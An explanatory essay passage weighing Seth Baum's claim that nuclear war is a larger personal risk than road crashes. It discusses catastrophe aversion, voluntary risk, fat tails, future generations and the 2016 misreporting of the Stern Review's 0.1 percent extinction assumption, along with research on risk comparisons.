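A global average risk is a poor estimate for most of the world's eight billion people. *The risk of nuclear war* (Baum, 2022) points out that analysts can break down crash data by people's age and where they live, but cannot do this for nuclear war. *Calculating Nuclear Risk* (Caughley, 2023) is more hopeful and lists weapons tests and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima among the other sources of evidence. These provide much evidence about how radiation affects people, but little about how likely a war is or who would survive it.

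The risk of dying in a road crash is easy to adjust for your circumstances. It averages roughly 80 micromorts a year in rich countries and a little over 200 in the poorest. Crashes are the leading cause of death worldwide for people aged 5 to 29, and new drivers are at particular risk.

Distance matters at least as much as age. American roads have about 1.26 deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel, or nearly 13 micromorts per thousand miles. At that rate, someone who drives 3,000 miles a year accounts for about 38 micromorts, and someone who drives 30,000 accounts for about 380. (The rate includes passengers and pedestrians, so the driver's own risk is lower, and lower still for a driver who stays sober and wears a seat belt.)

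Your risk of dying in a nuclear war also depends on where you live. Someone near a missile base or in a capital city is far more likely to die in the first hour than a farmer a thousand miles away. The risk from famine follows a different pattern, and in Xia's results people in Australia and New Zealand have some of the best chances of surviving.

Your break-even chance of war is your yearly road risk divided by your chance of dying if a war happens. This example uses two invented people and a war with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. One lives in central Washington, travels by train and has a road risk of 30 micromorts. If she has an 80 percent chance of dying in the war, it adds 800 micromorts, about 27 times her road risk. The other farms in New Zealand, drives long distances on country roads and has a road risk of 200 micromorts. If he has a 10 percent chance of dying in the war, it adds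 100 micromorts, half his road risk. Baum's claim would be true for her and false for him, even if they agreed on how likely the war is.

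## What does an equal chance of death leave out?

Peter Sandman, a consultant on how to talk to the public about risk, invented two hazards to show that people care about more than expected deaths. Hazard A causes 50 deaths a year, scattered across a country. Hazard B has a 10 percent chance of destroying one neighbourhood and killing all 5,000 of its residents within ten years. Both average 50 deaths a year. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) repeats the example from a 1987 article, along with its verdict that "A is probably acceptable and B is certainly not".

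Most people would probably agree, but the hazards differ in how evenly they spread the risk as well as in whether the deaths come together. Each resident of the neighbourhood has about a 1 percent chance of dying every year, or 10,000 micromorts, while hazard A gives each person in a country of 250 million a fifth of a micromort. The residents could object to that unfairness even if they thought 5,000 deaths at once no worse than 5,000 scattered ones. A cleaner test would confine both hazards to the same neighbourhood, with A killing 50 residents every year. Each resident would then have the same chance of dying from either hazard, and the hazards would differ only in whether the deaths come together.

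Expected mortality treats those two hazards as equal, and critics can fairly say that this ignores a lot. Defenders of Baum's claim can reasonably reply that it only compares a person's odds of being killed by nuclear war or a road crash, not which is worse or deserves more money. They can also argue that the comparison, if anything, understates the case for concern because most of what it leaves out would make nuclear war look worse, but that is true of only some of the omissions.

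### Deaths that come together

After a car crash, an ambulance takes the injured to a hospital, an insurer pays, and the victim's employer hires a replacement. A nuclear war could destroy the hospitals and employers along with the people who run them. This is the best reason to think that a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over a year of traffic. To show how one disaster can worsen another, Baum cites the influenza of 1918, which killed many more people than the First World War and might have been much milder without the war.

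Part of this loss already belongs in the comparison. People who die because the hospitals have gone count towards the share of people the war kills, so an estimate that omits them, as Xia's famine figures do, is too low. But a death rate can't include harm to the living, such as injury, grief, lost savings and the collapse of governments. Road crashes don't bring down governments, but they injure far more people than they kill, so comparing deaths leaves out some of their harm too.

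Because survivors grieve, it can be better for people to die together than separately. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) retells a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all of them live and a one in four chance that all of them die. Each person's chance of dying is one in four either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together because that would leave almost nobody bereaved. The American president and vice-president, however, fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both.

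So it matters who is left and how much they needed the dead. If a war killed a quarter of humanity at random, someone with ten close relatives and friends would have a 94 percent chance of losing at least one of them. Bombs and famines tend to kill families and neighbours together, which would lower that figure. But Schelling's argument depends on almost everyone who would grieve being on the same plane, so it does not apply to a war that leaves billions of survivors.

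Studies have found little public support for giving large disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich call people "catastrophe averse" if, given two risks with the same expected deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls vary less. Of the 19 results they list from studies of choices about lives, three show catastrophe aversion, 13 show the reverse, and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or spread across separate ones. Only 20 percent said the single accident, while 67 percent said the separate ones.

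These answers are weak evidence about nuclear war. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, too few to threaten a country's hospitals or government. One study went up to 200 million deaths, and it also found the reverse of catastrophe aversion. Some answers may also reflect a failure of imagination. Rheinberger and Treich describe "psychophysical numbing", in which each further death in a large total moves people less than the one before. In another of the studies, people wanted to hold officials responsible for many small accidents but attributed a rare large one to chance.

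Fairness affects the answers too. In one experiment, 53 people decided how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10 percent chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent chance and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent chance. Ten people die on average under either plan, but the equal plan has a slightly wider spread of possible death tolls. All but one of the 53 chose the equal plan anyway, presumably because it was fair.

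People may also care less about a danger because others share it. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked people how much they would pay to remove a small chance of a catastrophic financial loss. People offered less when others shared the risk than when they faced the same risk alone. Money is a poor stand-in for lives, and the losses were imaginary. Still, if people feel the same way about nuclear war, their lack of alarm doesn't show that they have considered the danger and judged it small.

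Some safety regulators do treat large accidents differently. They draw an FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people, and compare it with a limit:

highest tolerable frequency of accidents killing N or more = constant ÷ N^slope

With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in an aversion to catastrophe. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets one point on such a line. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit for 500 or more deaths would then be once in 50,000 years with a slope of 1 and once in 500,000 years with a slope of 2.

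Almost no road crash kills 50 people, so traffic hardly shows up on a chart of this kind, however many people it kills in total. Nuclear war would lie far beyond the chart's range. If the line is extended with a slope of 1, the limit for a war that kills 80 million people is once in eight billion years, and a yearly chance of 0.1 percent is eight million times higher. That number should not be taken seriously, because HSE based its rule on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the rule may not even suit burst dams or crushes in stadiums.

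HSE is also less strict about large accidents than its chart suggests. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with dangerous substances, tells inspectors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's policy, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to enforce improvements when the only concern is how many people might die together. Rheinberger and Treich object that limits of this kind have little basis in theory.

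The law professor Cass Sunstein offers a case closer in scale to nuclear war. One problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing two thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He seems right, and so do the defenders in this case, because the loss would probably end the country as a working society. The surveys of small accidents could not test the effect of a loss like that.

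### Choice and control

People choose to drive, and they can slow down, wear a seat belt or stay off the road late at night. Hardly anyone chooses to live under the threat of nuclear war, and most of the people who starve in Xia's simulations live in countries that took no part in the fighting. If it is worse to impose a danger on someone than to let them choose it, a micromort from nuclear war should count for more than one from driving.

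In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when it is voluntary. He compared the benefits and death rates of various activities and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Writers on risk have often repeated this figure, but it is fragile. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed his data. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no estimate of its benefit. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the remaining data, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between them.

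Motor vehicles were one of the four points, and Starr classed driving as an involuntary risk, along with electric power and air travel. That makes his result an awkward basis for treating road deaths as voluntary. His classification was defensible, since many people have no other way to get to work. Drivers also kill pedestrians and cyclists, and a careful driver can be killed by a drunk one.

HSE's limits suggest a much smaller adjustment than Starr's. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, and one in 10,000 (100 micromorts) as the most that anyone should impose on the public. Part of this tenfold difference may reflect the benefit workers get from their jobs. The world's average road risk of 149 micromorts a year would exceed the public limit, as would several of the estimates for nuclear war.

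Dread probably matters as well as choice. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that feelings such as dread strongly affect how people judge a risk. Rheinberger and Treich use dread and control to explain why two similar studies had opposite results. In one, people choosing between energy sources gave extra weight to a catastrophic nuclear accident. In the other, people choosing between road safety policies gave large accidents less weight per death, so that one crash with six deaths counted for about as much as four and a half separate deaths.

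Dread and lack of control do not themselves change a person's chance of dying, so they have no place in a calculation of personal odds. But they matter when people decide what risks they may impose on one another. Someone who accepts 100 micromorts a year for the use of a car has not agreed to let a foreign government add another 100. Leaving out these factors also makes nuclear war look less bad than it is, though nobody has a defensible figure for how much.

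### Counted deaths and judged deaths

Governments count road deaths, while the figure for nuclear war depends on judgement. Scouras uses the Doomsday Clock to show how rough such judgement can be. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set the clock since 1947 to show how close the world is to midnight, or nuclear war. Nobody has defined its scale, so ten minutes to midnight need not mean half the danger of five. The *Bulletin* set the clock furthest from midnight, at 17 minutes, in 1991, the year of an attempted coup against the Soviet leader. The clock's setting also did not reflect the Cuban missile crisis, which began and ended while the clock showed danger declining.

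Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, has a deeper objection to comparing these two kinds of risk. Road deaths are thin-tailed, meaning extreme years are so rare that they barely affect the average. Crash deaths cannot plausibly rise tenfold next year, because that would take millions of extra crashes, and one crash seldom causes another. War deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a single event can kill more people than all earlier ones combined, so the average over past years is a poor guide to the true risk. For example, eighty years without an accidental nuclear war is little evidence of whether its yearly chance is 0.01 percent or 1 percent.

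Respondents to the 2008 survey of experts on catastrophic risk thought a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people was only about a third as likely as one that kills at least a million, which implies a very fat tail. If the chances fall smoothly between those two points, wars that kill at least a billion people account for more than four fifths of the expected deaths, though no such war is on record.

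Some fat-tailed risks have an average that is infinite or impossible to pin down. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down for these risks, in what he called a dismal theorem. Comparing personal odds avoids the worst of this problem, because a person's average chance of dying in a war must lie between 0 and 1. But that average is still hard to estimate, because it depends mostly on the worst wars, about which people know least.

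Taleb's point is strongest against people who dismiss nuclear war because roads have killed tens of millions of people since 1945 and nuclear war has killed nobody. Baum does not rely on the record in that way, and a fat tail supports his warning that decades without a nuclear war prove little. But a fat tail gives no reason to think that his figures are too low. The guesses about the worst wars could be far too high, so comparing counted road deaths with a judgment about nuclear war makes the answer less certain, but does not reliably make nuclear war look worse.

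### People not yet born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. One percent of today's population is 80 million people, and if they survived, humanity could recover and continue for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. Expected mortality includes those 80 million deaths but not the loss of the lives that would have followed.

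Even a small chance of extinction could account for most of the expected loss from a nuclear war, for someone who counts the lives of people not yet born. Suppose a war kills two billion people and has a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, which would otherwise have had ten trillion more members. The expected loss of future lives is ten billion, five times the number of people the war kills. Road crashes also kill people who would have had children, but they do not threaten human extinction.

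Scouras thinks there is no chance of extinction, and sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. He points to a series of fears that came to nothing. In 1942 physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the nitrogen in the air. Later people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, and then they feared the loss of the ozone layer. Scouras considers nuclear winter the latest in the series and says that few scientists regard it as a threat to the species.

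More than a thousand nuclear tests have ruled out the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but no test can show how people would fare after a large war. In reviewing the evidence, Baum finds less certainty than Scouras does. A group of biologists wrote in 1983 that human extinction seemed unlikely but they could not rule it out. In 2010 Robock thought it would not happen, because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Baum replies that a better chance does not guarantee survival, and that Robock had studied the environment, not how survivors would cope.

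Xia's worst case, in which about a fifth of humanity has food, also makes extinction look very unlikely. But Parfit's argument still applies unless extinction is impossible, and Scouras argues only that it is very unlikely. Many people also think that someone who is never born loses nothing, so they can reject the ten billion in the example without disputing any of the science. They might still care that a nuclear war could set civilisation back by centuries, as Scouras says it could, because people would actually be born into that world. Any weight they give to this harm makes nuclear war worse relative to road crashes.

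### What an extra effort would achieve

A bigger danger is not always the better one to work on. *Improving Risk Communication* gives the example of a city that could install traffic lights. Officials want to know how many deaths the lights would prevent, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For any danger,

deaths prevented = expected deaths × share of the risk that the effort removes

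Suppose nuclear war carries an average risk of 250 micromorts a year, or two million expected deaths a year worldwide. A road safety programme that removed 1 percent of road deaths would save about 12,000 people a year. Spending the same money on preventing nuclear war would save as many only if it removed at least 0.6 percent of the risk. If it removed 0.1 percent, it would save an average of 2,000 lives a year, and road safety would be the better choice even though nuclear war was the greater danger.

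A city can count crashes before and after it installs a traffic light, but a government can't measure the effect of a better hotline to Moscow this way. Some measures might remove a large share of the risk. In Barrett's model, the median risk of war by false alarm falls by two thirds if countries keep their missile submarines away from each other's coasts. Other measures might not reduce the risk, or even increase it. Scouras argues that nobody knows whether many proposed measures would reduce the total risk. Smaller arsenals would probably make the worst war less deadly, but they might also make a war more likely if leaders feared it less.

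The size of a risk is an even poorer guide to what an individual should do about it. Sandman observes that any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, while few people can say what they could do to prevent a nuclear war. Someone who is four times as likely to die in a nuclear war as on the road should still fasten their seat belt, because it takes two seconds and makes a crash less likely to kill them.

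This omission can therefore favour either danger. A defender of Baum's claim can fairly say that it was never about where to spend the next pound or hour, but then the claim cannot by itself justify spending more on preventing nuclear war.

### What nuclear weapons may prevent

The size of a risk also leaves out the benefits of its source. HSE notes that electricity kills several people a year but saves many more by lighting homes and running life-support machines. Roads carry food and ambulances. If nuclear weapons have prevented large conventional wars, abolishing them would lead to deaths.

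Baum finds that supporters of rapid nuclear disarmament stress how much worse nuclear weapons make a war, while opponents stress how much less likely the weapons make one. Both could be right, and whether rapid disarmament reduces the overall risk would then depend on which effect is larger.

Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1 percent chance each year of a conventional war that killed 1 percent of humanity, and that the weapons cut this chance to 0.2 percent. They would then lower each person's average risk of death by 80 micromorts a year. With CEARCH's yearly chance of nuclear war, the risk of such a war adds 50 micromorts a year without nuclear winter and 250 with it. On these partly invented numbers, the weapons make people safer if a nuclear war would not cause nuclear winter, and put them in more danger if it would.

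Baum made a similar argument for rapid disarmament in 2015, because nuclear winter would make a nuclear war so much worse than a conventional one. A few years later he was no longer convinced, partly because the analysis had ignored how civilisation might develop in the long run.

The evidence that nuclear weapons have prevented large wars is weaker than their supporters often suggest. The US government's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* included a graph in which war deaths, as a share of the world's population, fall to their lowest level since 1600 after the bomb appears. Scouras and two colleagues could not reproduce the graph from the information provided. They found that it was distorted because it combined incompatible databases and used time periods of different lengths. When they redrew it year by year, the death rate since the Second World War looked much like that of many earlier periods.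 Relatively peaceful periods have often followed major wars, so the present one might have come without nuclear weapons.

That removes a bad argument for deterrence, but it doesn't show that deterrence fails. Nuclear-armed states have been very cautious about fighting one another directly, and fear of nuclear weapons is an obvious explanation. Scouras also found that the worst wars have become deadlier over the centuries, which would make preventing the next one more valuable, whether deterrence or something else prevents it.

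The defenders' answer fails here, because counting the wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented would make the weapons look better. It would not change anyone's chance of dying in a nuclear war, so it does not affect Baum's claim about personal odds. But his audience in Vienna was mostly governments, and a government deciding whether to disarm needs to know how likely its citizens would be to die in the wars that might follow.

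## Do comparisons with everyday hazards inform the public or mislead it?

In April 2016, sixteen months after Baum spoke in Vienna, *The Atlantic* brought a bolder version of his comparison to a much larger audience. It reported that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, than in a car crash. Within two weeks the researchers behind the comparison published a correction, because one of the two numbers they had compared was not an estimate of risk.

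### From discount rate to headline

The number came from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006. Anyone who adds up costs and benefits over centuries has to decide how much weight to give people who will live far in the future. Economists usually give them a little less, as the online post *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains, because humanity might die out before they are born. Stern's team assumed a 0.1 percent chance of that each year, so

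weight given to welfare T years from now = (1 − 0.001)^T

Welfare a hundred years from now then counts for 90 percent as much as welfare today. If the team had assumed a 1 percent chance, it would count for only 37 percent, and preventing distant climate damage would look much less worthwhile. The economists needed some number, but they did not get it by studying how humanity might die out. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) class it as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), members of Stern's team called economic models of this kind "grossly simplistic" and said theirs had only supplemented the main argument.

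Ten years after the Review, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that it had "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Most of them worked at the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. They said elsewhere in the report that nobody can estimate this risk robustly, but they also gave a full page to a two-sentence pull-quote comparing it with the risk of dying in a car crash. The quote kept the word "suggested" and introduced the comparison with "If this estimate is correct".

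According to Sandman's *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Robinson Meyer then focused on the comparison in an article in *The Atlantic* on April 29. The subtitle quoted the second half of that sentence without the "if". A blog that reposted part of the article, *the most important report ever human* (2016), preserves the original wording: the Review "estimated a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction every year".

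A scathing critique on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number. The Global Priorities Project accepted this in its errata and linked to the critique, although the two sides disagreed about how innocent the mistake had been. *The Atlantic* rewrote its article and admitted in a note that it had presented a modelling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate". But the note misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance", or 1 percent a year, which is ten times too high. At that rate, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

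Sandman says it is not rare for modelling numbers to turn into risk estimates in this way. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News media widely reported this as the agency's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

### A sound sum with a bad input

The arithmetic itself holds up. An American's chance of dying in a crash is 1 in 9,395 a year, which over 78 years comes to about 1 in 120, or 0.83 percent. (Geier turned 1 in 120 into 1.2 percent in *Fortune*.) For extinction,

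chance within a century = 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5 percent

That is about eleven times the lifetime risk of a crash, but it compares extinction risk over a hundred years with crash risk over 78. Over 78 years the chance of extinction would be 7.5 percent, or nine times the crash risk. Even with the world's road death rate of 149 micromorts a year instead of the American one, a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction is almost seven times as large, so "more than five times" was, if anything, an understatement.

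But the comparison depends entirely on the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 percent a year. If the true chance were 0.01 percent, the two risks would be about equal for an American. If it were 0.001 percent, death in a road crash would be ten times likelier. The Stern Review doesn't help anyone choose between these figures, because it was not an attempt to measure the risk.

The claim could instead rest on a 2008 survey, cited by Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian in Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, in which experts put the chance of human extinction this century at 19 percent. That is a little over 0.2 percent a year, which would roughly double the ratio. Those experts were at least answering the right question, but Beard and colleagues quote the survey's organisers as saying that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey shows that some informed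 people are very worried, but it is too weak to support a comparison with counted deaths.

Readers can also mistake what the number covers. Stern's 0.1 percent a year is for events that kill everyone, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were mostly concerned with catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. A reader who applies Stern's figure to these smaller catastrophes gets 0.001 × 0.1, or 100 micromorts a year, slightly below the American road rate. By Sandman's count, only two events in history have killed a tenth of the world's people, and both were pandemics.

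Baum's comparison is better supported. Its inputs are also very uncertain, but they come from attempts to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Beard and colleagues name Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice.

### The correction did not catch up

Other outlets repeated the claim almost at once, and some changed it. In *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, Harthorne (2016) wrote on the news site Newser the same day that the dangers on the list were likelier to kill readers than a car crash only if all were combined. This version contradicts Baum's claim about nuclear war, and Stern's number cannot support it because that number does not separate the causes of extinction.

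*Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, credited the 0.1 percent to the Global Challenges Foundation, which had published the report. The post described it as the yearly risk of extinction from climate change "or an accidental nuclear war". Economists had chosen the number to weigh the interests of future generations, not to estimate the risk of extinction from those two causes in particular.

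Some of these pages were never corrected. Geier's article of May 4, 2016, which claims that the Stern Review's authors "believe" the 0.1 percent figure, had no correction as of April 2026. Torres and Boghossian correctly describe the number as an assumption, yet they still tell readers that people are at least 9.5 times more likely to die from human extinction than in a car crash. Their page had no correction as of August 2026. In late 2025, *The end is nigh!*, on the bioethics news site BioEdge, still presented the figure as something scientists had suggested.

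These few pages show that copies of the article stayed uncorrected after the original was corrected, but not how many people still believe the claim. Fading interest may be one reason the copies were left alone. The journalist Faye Flam wrote about the controversy for *Bloomberg News*, but on May 17, less than three weeks after the *Atlantic* story became news, her editors decided not to run her article because they thought readers had lost interest. Beard and colleagues see a wider problem in research on existential risk, where scholars keep repeating bad and even discredited science. They add that the media and policymakers readily accept a personal estimate when it is attached to a well-known name, as Stern's was.

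### What a frightening number does to people

Sandman thought the underlying point survived the mistake, since people take precautions against car crashes even though the odds are low, and could do the same for catastrophes. He is right that this argument needs no exact figure, but it does need the risk to be large enough to matter, which the incorrect figure was supposed to show.

Sandman was more critical of the idea that a statistic would make people act. A catastrophe is awful, which calls for precautions, but also unlikely, which suggests there is no need to worry. He thinks people find it hard to hold both thoughts at once, so they fix on one and play down the other. Their choice depends mainly on what he calls outrage, meaning how upsetting they find the situation. Driving is familiar and drivers feel in control, so it causes little outrage for a danger of its size.

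By that reasoning nuclear war should terrify everyone, but Sandman gives several reasons why it often doesn't. Some people are too frightened to think about it, and he believes louder warnings drive them further into denial. He thinks this fear led many people at the height of the Cold War to underestimate the chance of a nuclear exchange. Others feel helpless, or see prevention as somebody else's job. People may also treat a very small chance as zero, especially when the disaster would be bigger than any they have heard of. It may therefore be easier to worry them about a pandemic that kills millions than about one that kills billions.

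Sandman's last reason is that people may dislike the remedy more than the danger. When he campaigned in the 1980s for a freeze on nuclear weapons, he found that many people agreed with him about the risk of war but feared Soviet domination more.

Geier ended by telling *Fortune* readers to be safe in their cars but not to "sweat it too much", because "We're all doomed anyway". This was a joke, but readers could seriously draw the same fatalistic conclusion from the comparison, and it would not lead anyone to support arms control or fasten a seat belt.

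Sandman argues that people torn between thinking a catastrophe is unlikely and thinking it would be terrible tend to supply whichever half of the argument the speaker leaves out. He therefore recommends that someone who wants to alarm them stress how unlikely it is and let them answer that it would be terrible. If he is right, Baum's claim could backfire with these people. When told that nuclear war is likelier than they thought, they might look for reasons why it isn't.

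Sandman bases most of this on four decades of advising companies, agencies and campaigners. His examples are not controlled tests, and people who shrug off a warning may not believe it. His claim that teaching people the statistics does "shockingly little good" is too sweeping, because an experiment by two of his co-authors and a colleague found that a table of comparisons can change people's minds, at least for a while.

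### Reactors and meteorites

Officials were comparing risks with everyday hazards to reassure people long before Baum did so to alarm them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, in which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used fault trees to estimate the danger from 100 nuclear power plants. The summary listed an American's yearly chance of dying from various causes, including 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents.

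Critics objected that the reactor figure covered only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group also thought the summary described the full study poorly. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

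The motor vehicle figure came from counting tens of thousands of deaths a year, while the reactor figure came from multiplying estimated failure rates. Putting them in one table made them look equally reliable. The 2016 comparison had the same fault, though it was meant to frighten people rather than calm them.

Torres and Boghossian tell readers that a meteorite is likelier to kill them than lightning, and lightning likelier than a terrorist, so they should worry more about meteorites than about the Islamic State. That conclusion doesn't follow even if the odds are right, because terrorists can adapt and recruit, and what governments do about them affects the risk.

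### A ranking for plant managers

Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) wrote *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* to help the American chemical industry explain pollution to people who lived near its plants. The manual sorted risk comparisons into five ranks, from those the public was most likely to accept to those most likely to anger it. Sandman later wrote that the client had mainly wanted the appendices of risk data, and that the three of them wrote the rest of the manual to soften them.

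The manual does not discuss nuclear war, so the right-hand column below applies its ranks to figures from earlier sections.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison | An equivalent for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as different people estimate it | CEARCH puts the yearly chance of a large war at 0.1 percent, and Hellman puts it at 1 percent |
| 2 | Acting against not acting, one solution against another, or the same risk in another place | In Barrett's model, keeping submarines away from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent |
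| 3 | Average risk against peak risk, or one source of a harm against all its sources | An ordinary day against a day in a crisis like that of 1962 |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or against other risks from the same source | Deaths in a nuclear war against deaths in the conventional wars that the weapons may prevent |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Nuclear war against car crashes |

Baum's comparison is in the manual's bottom rank, "rarely acceptable". The manual's classic bad example is a plant manager who tells a public meeting that the factory's fumes are less dangerous than the drive there. To the audience, this sounds like two false arguments, that a smaller risk must be more acceptable and that people who drive have given up their right to object to the fumes. According to the manual, listeners may react even worse to a comparison with an unfamiliar danger in a familiar food, such as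 the natural poison in peanut butter, because they find it patronising.

The objection is weaker against Baum. He told his audience that the imposed risk was larger than the familiar one, so nobody could take him to mean that drivers had no right to complain about it. Covello and colleagues also accept that a comparison they rank low is sometimes the only way to make a point, and they want speakers to acknowledge when a risk is serious.

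Still, driving and nuclear war differ in nearly every respect that the manual lists as important to the public, including dread, control, familiarity, whether people choose the risk and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Baum's comparison passes one test in Sandman's *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993) because it includes at least one risk smaller than the one under discussion, which is a sign of trying to show the risk's size and not just to win an argument. It fails another test, that the speaker be really sure of the data on both risks.

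### Two tests with different answers

The ranking came from experience, and other researchers soon tested it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people how acceptable they found 14 sample statements from the manual. In the manual's scenario, a plant manager has to explain a risk of 0.007 extra cancers a year among 3,500 people. That is two per million people a year, which is hard to picture without a comparison. Roth and colleagues found no correlation between people's judgements and the manual's ranking.

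People even rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had co-written the manual, agreed in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* that earlier critics might have been too hard on such comparisons, which an editorial in *Nature* had called "the kindergarten of risk". But they saw good reasons for caution. The scenario described a calm meeting, and an angry or distrustful audience might react differently. The sample statement also told people that its only purpose was to put the risk in context, a caveat that speakers often leave out.

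Slovic and his colleagues then described their own test in a more hostile setting. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in an invented trial. In the case, a company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and pupils who spent three years there faced an extra lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. The jurors rated the risk from 1 to 7 and decided whether the company was guilty of exposing pupils and staff to unreasonable risk.

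| What the jurors saw | Number of jurors | Average risk rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and a table of other risks | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the table and an expert's criticism of it | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The table listed 88,000 deaths per million people from smoking a pack a day for twenty years, 170 from a daily diet drink and 11 from peanut butter. An expert for the company used it to argue that the school was safe. The asbestos risk looked tiny by comparison, and guilty verdicts fell by almost half. In the last group, an expert for the school eliminated this effect by answering that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, that pupils had not chosen the asbestos, and that the average might hide much higher levels during repairs.

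The groups were small, so the fall from 54 to 30 percent amounts to about six people in a group of 27, and Slovic and colleagues asked for caution. Asbestos in a school is also a very different hazard from nuclear war. Still, the experiment suggests that a comparison can be persuasive as long as nobody challenges it, which makes it a poor basis for a campaign with well-informed opponents. A scientist who doubted nuclear winter could challenge Baum's claim simply by asking where the probability came from.

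In 2001, Sandman conceded that research had not borne out all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but insisted that its advice about the worst comparisons "holds firm", especially when people are already upset. Roth's result counts against that advice for calm audiences. The mock trial gives it some support for angry ones, although it did not involve a real public meeting. Slovic and colleagues sensibly recommended testing a message before relying on it.

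### What people know about nuclear winter

Besides comparing the odds of dying in a nuclear war and in a road crash, one can inform people by describing what a nuclear war would do. Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge tried this in January 2023 in an online survey of 3,000 adults, half of them in the United States and half in Britain. He published the results in *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control*.

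Few people knew much about nuclear winter. Only 7.5 percent of the Americans and 3.2 percent of the Britons said they had heard about it from recent media or culture. Slightly more, 9 and 5.4 percent, remembered it from the 1980s, so the studies of the past two decades seem to have reached fewer people than Sagan did.

Ingram also gave his respondents invented news reports in which Russia had attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and asked how the West should respond. Half of them saw graphics about nuclear winter as well. Fewer than one in five people in either country supported nuclear retaliation. Among those who saw the graphics, support was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain.

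These falls are relative, so if about 18 percent of people favoured retaliation without the graphics, support dropped by only two or three percentage points. With about 750 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size in one country. The fact that support fell in both countries is more suggestive, but the survey measured opinions shortly after people saw the graphics. It cannot show whether the effect would last, or whether public opinion would influence a president with minutes to decide.

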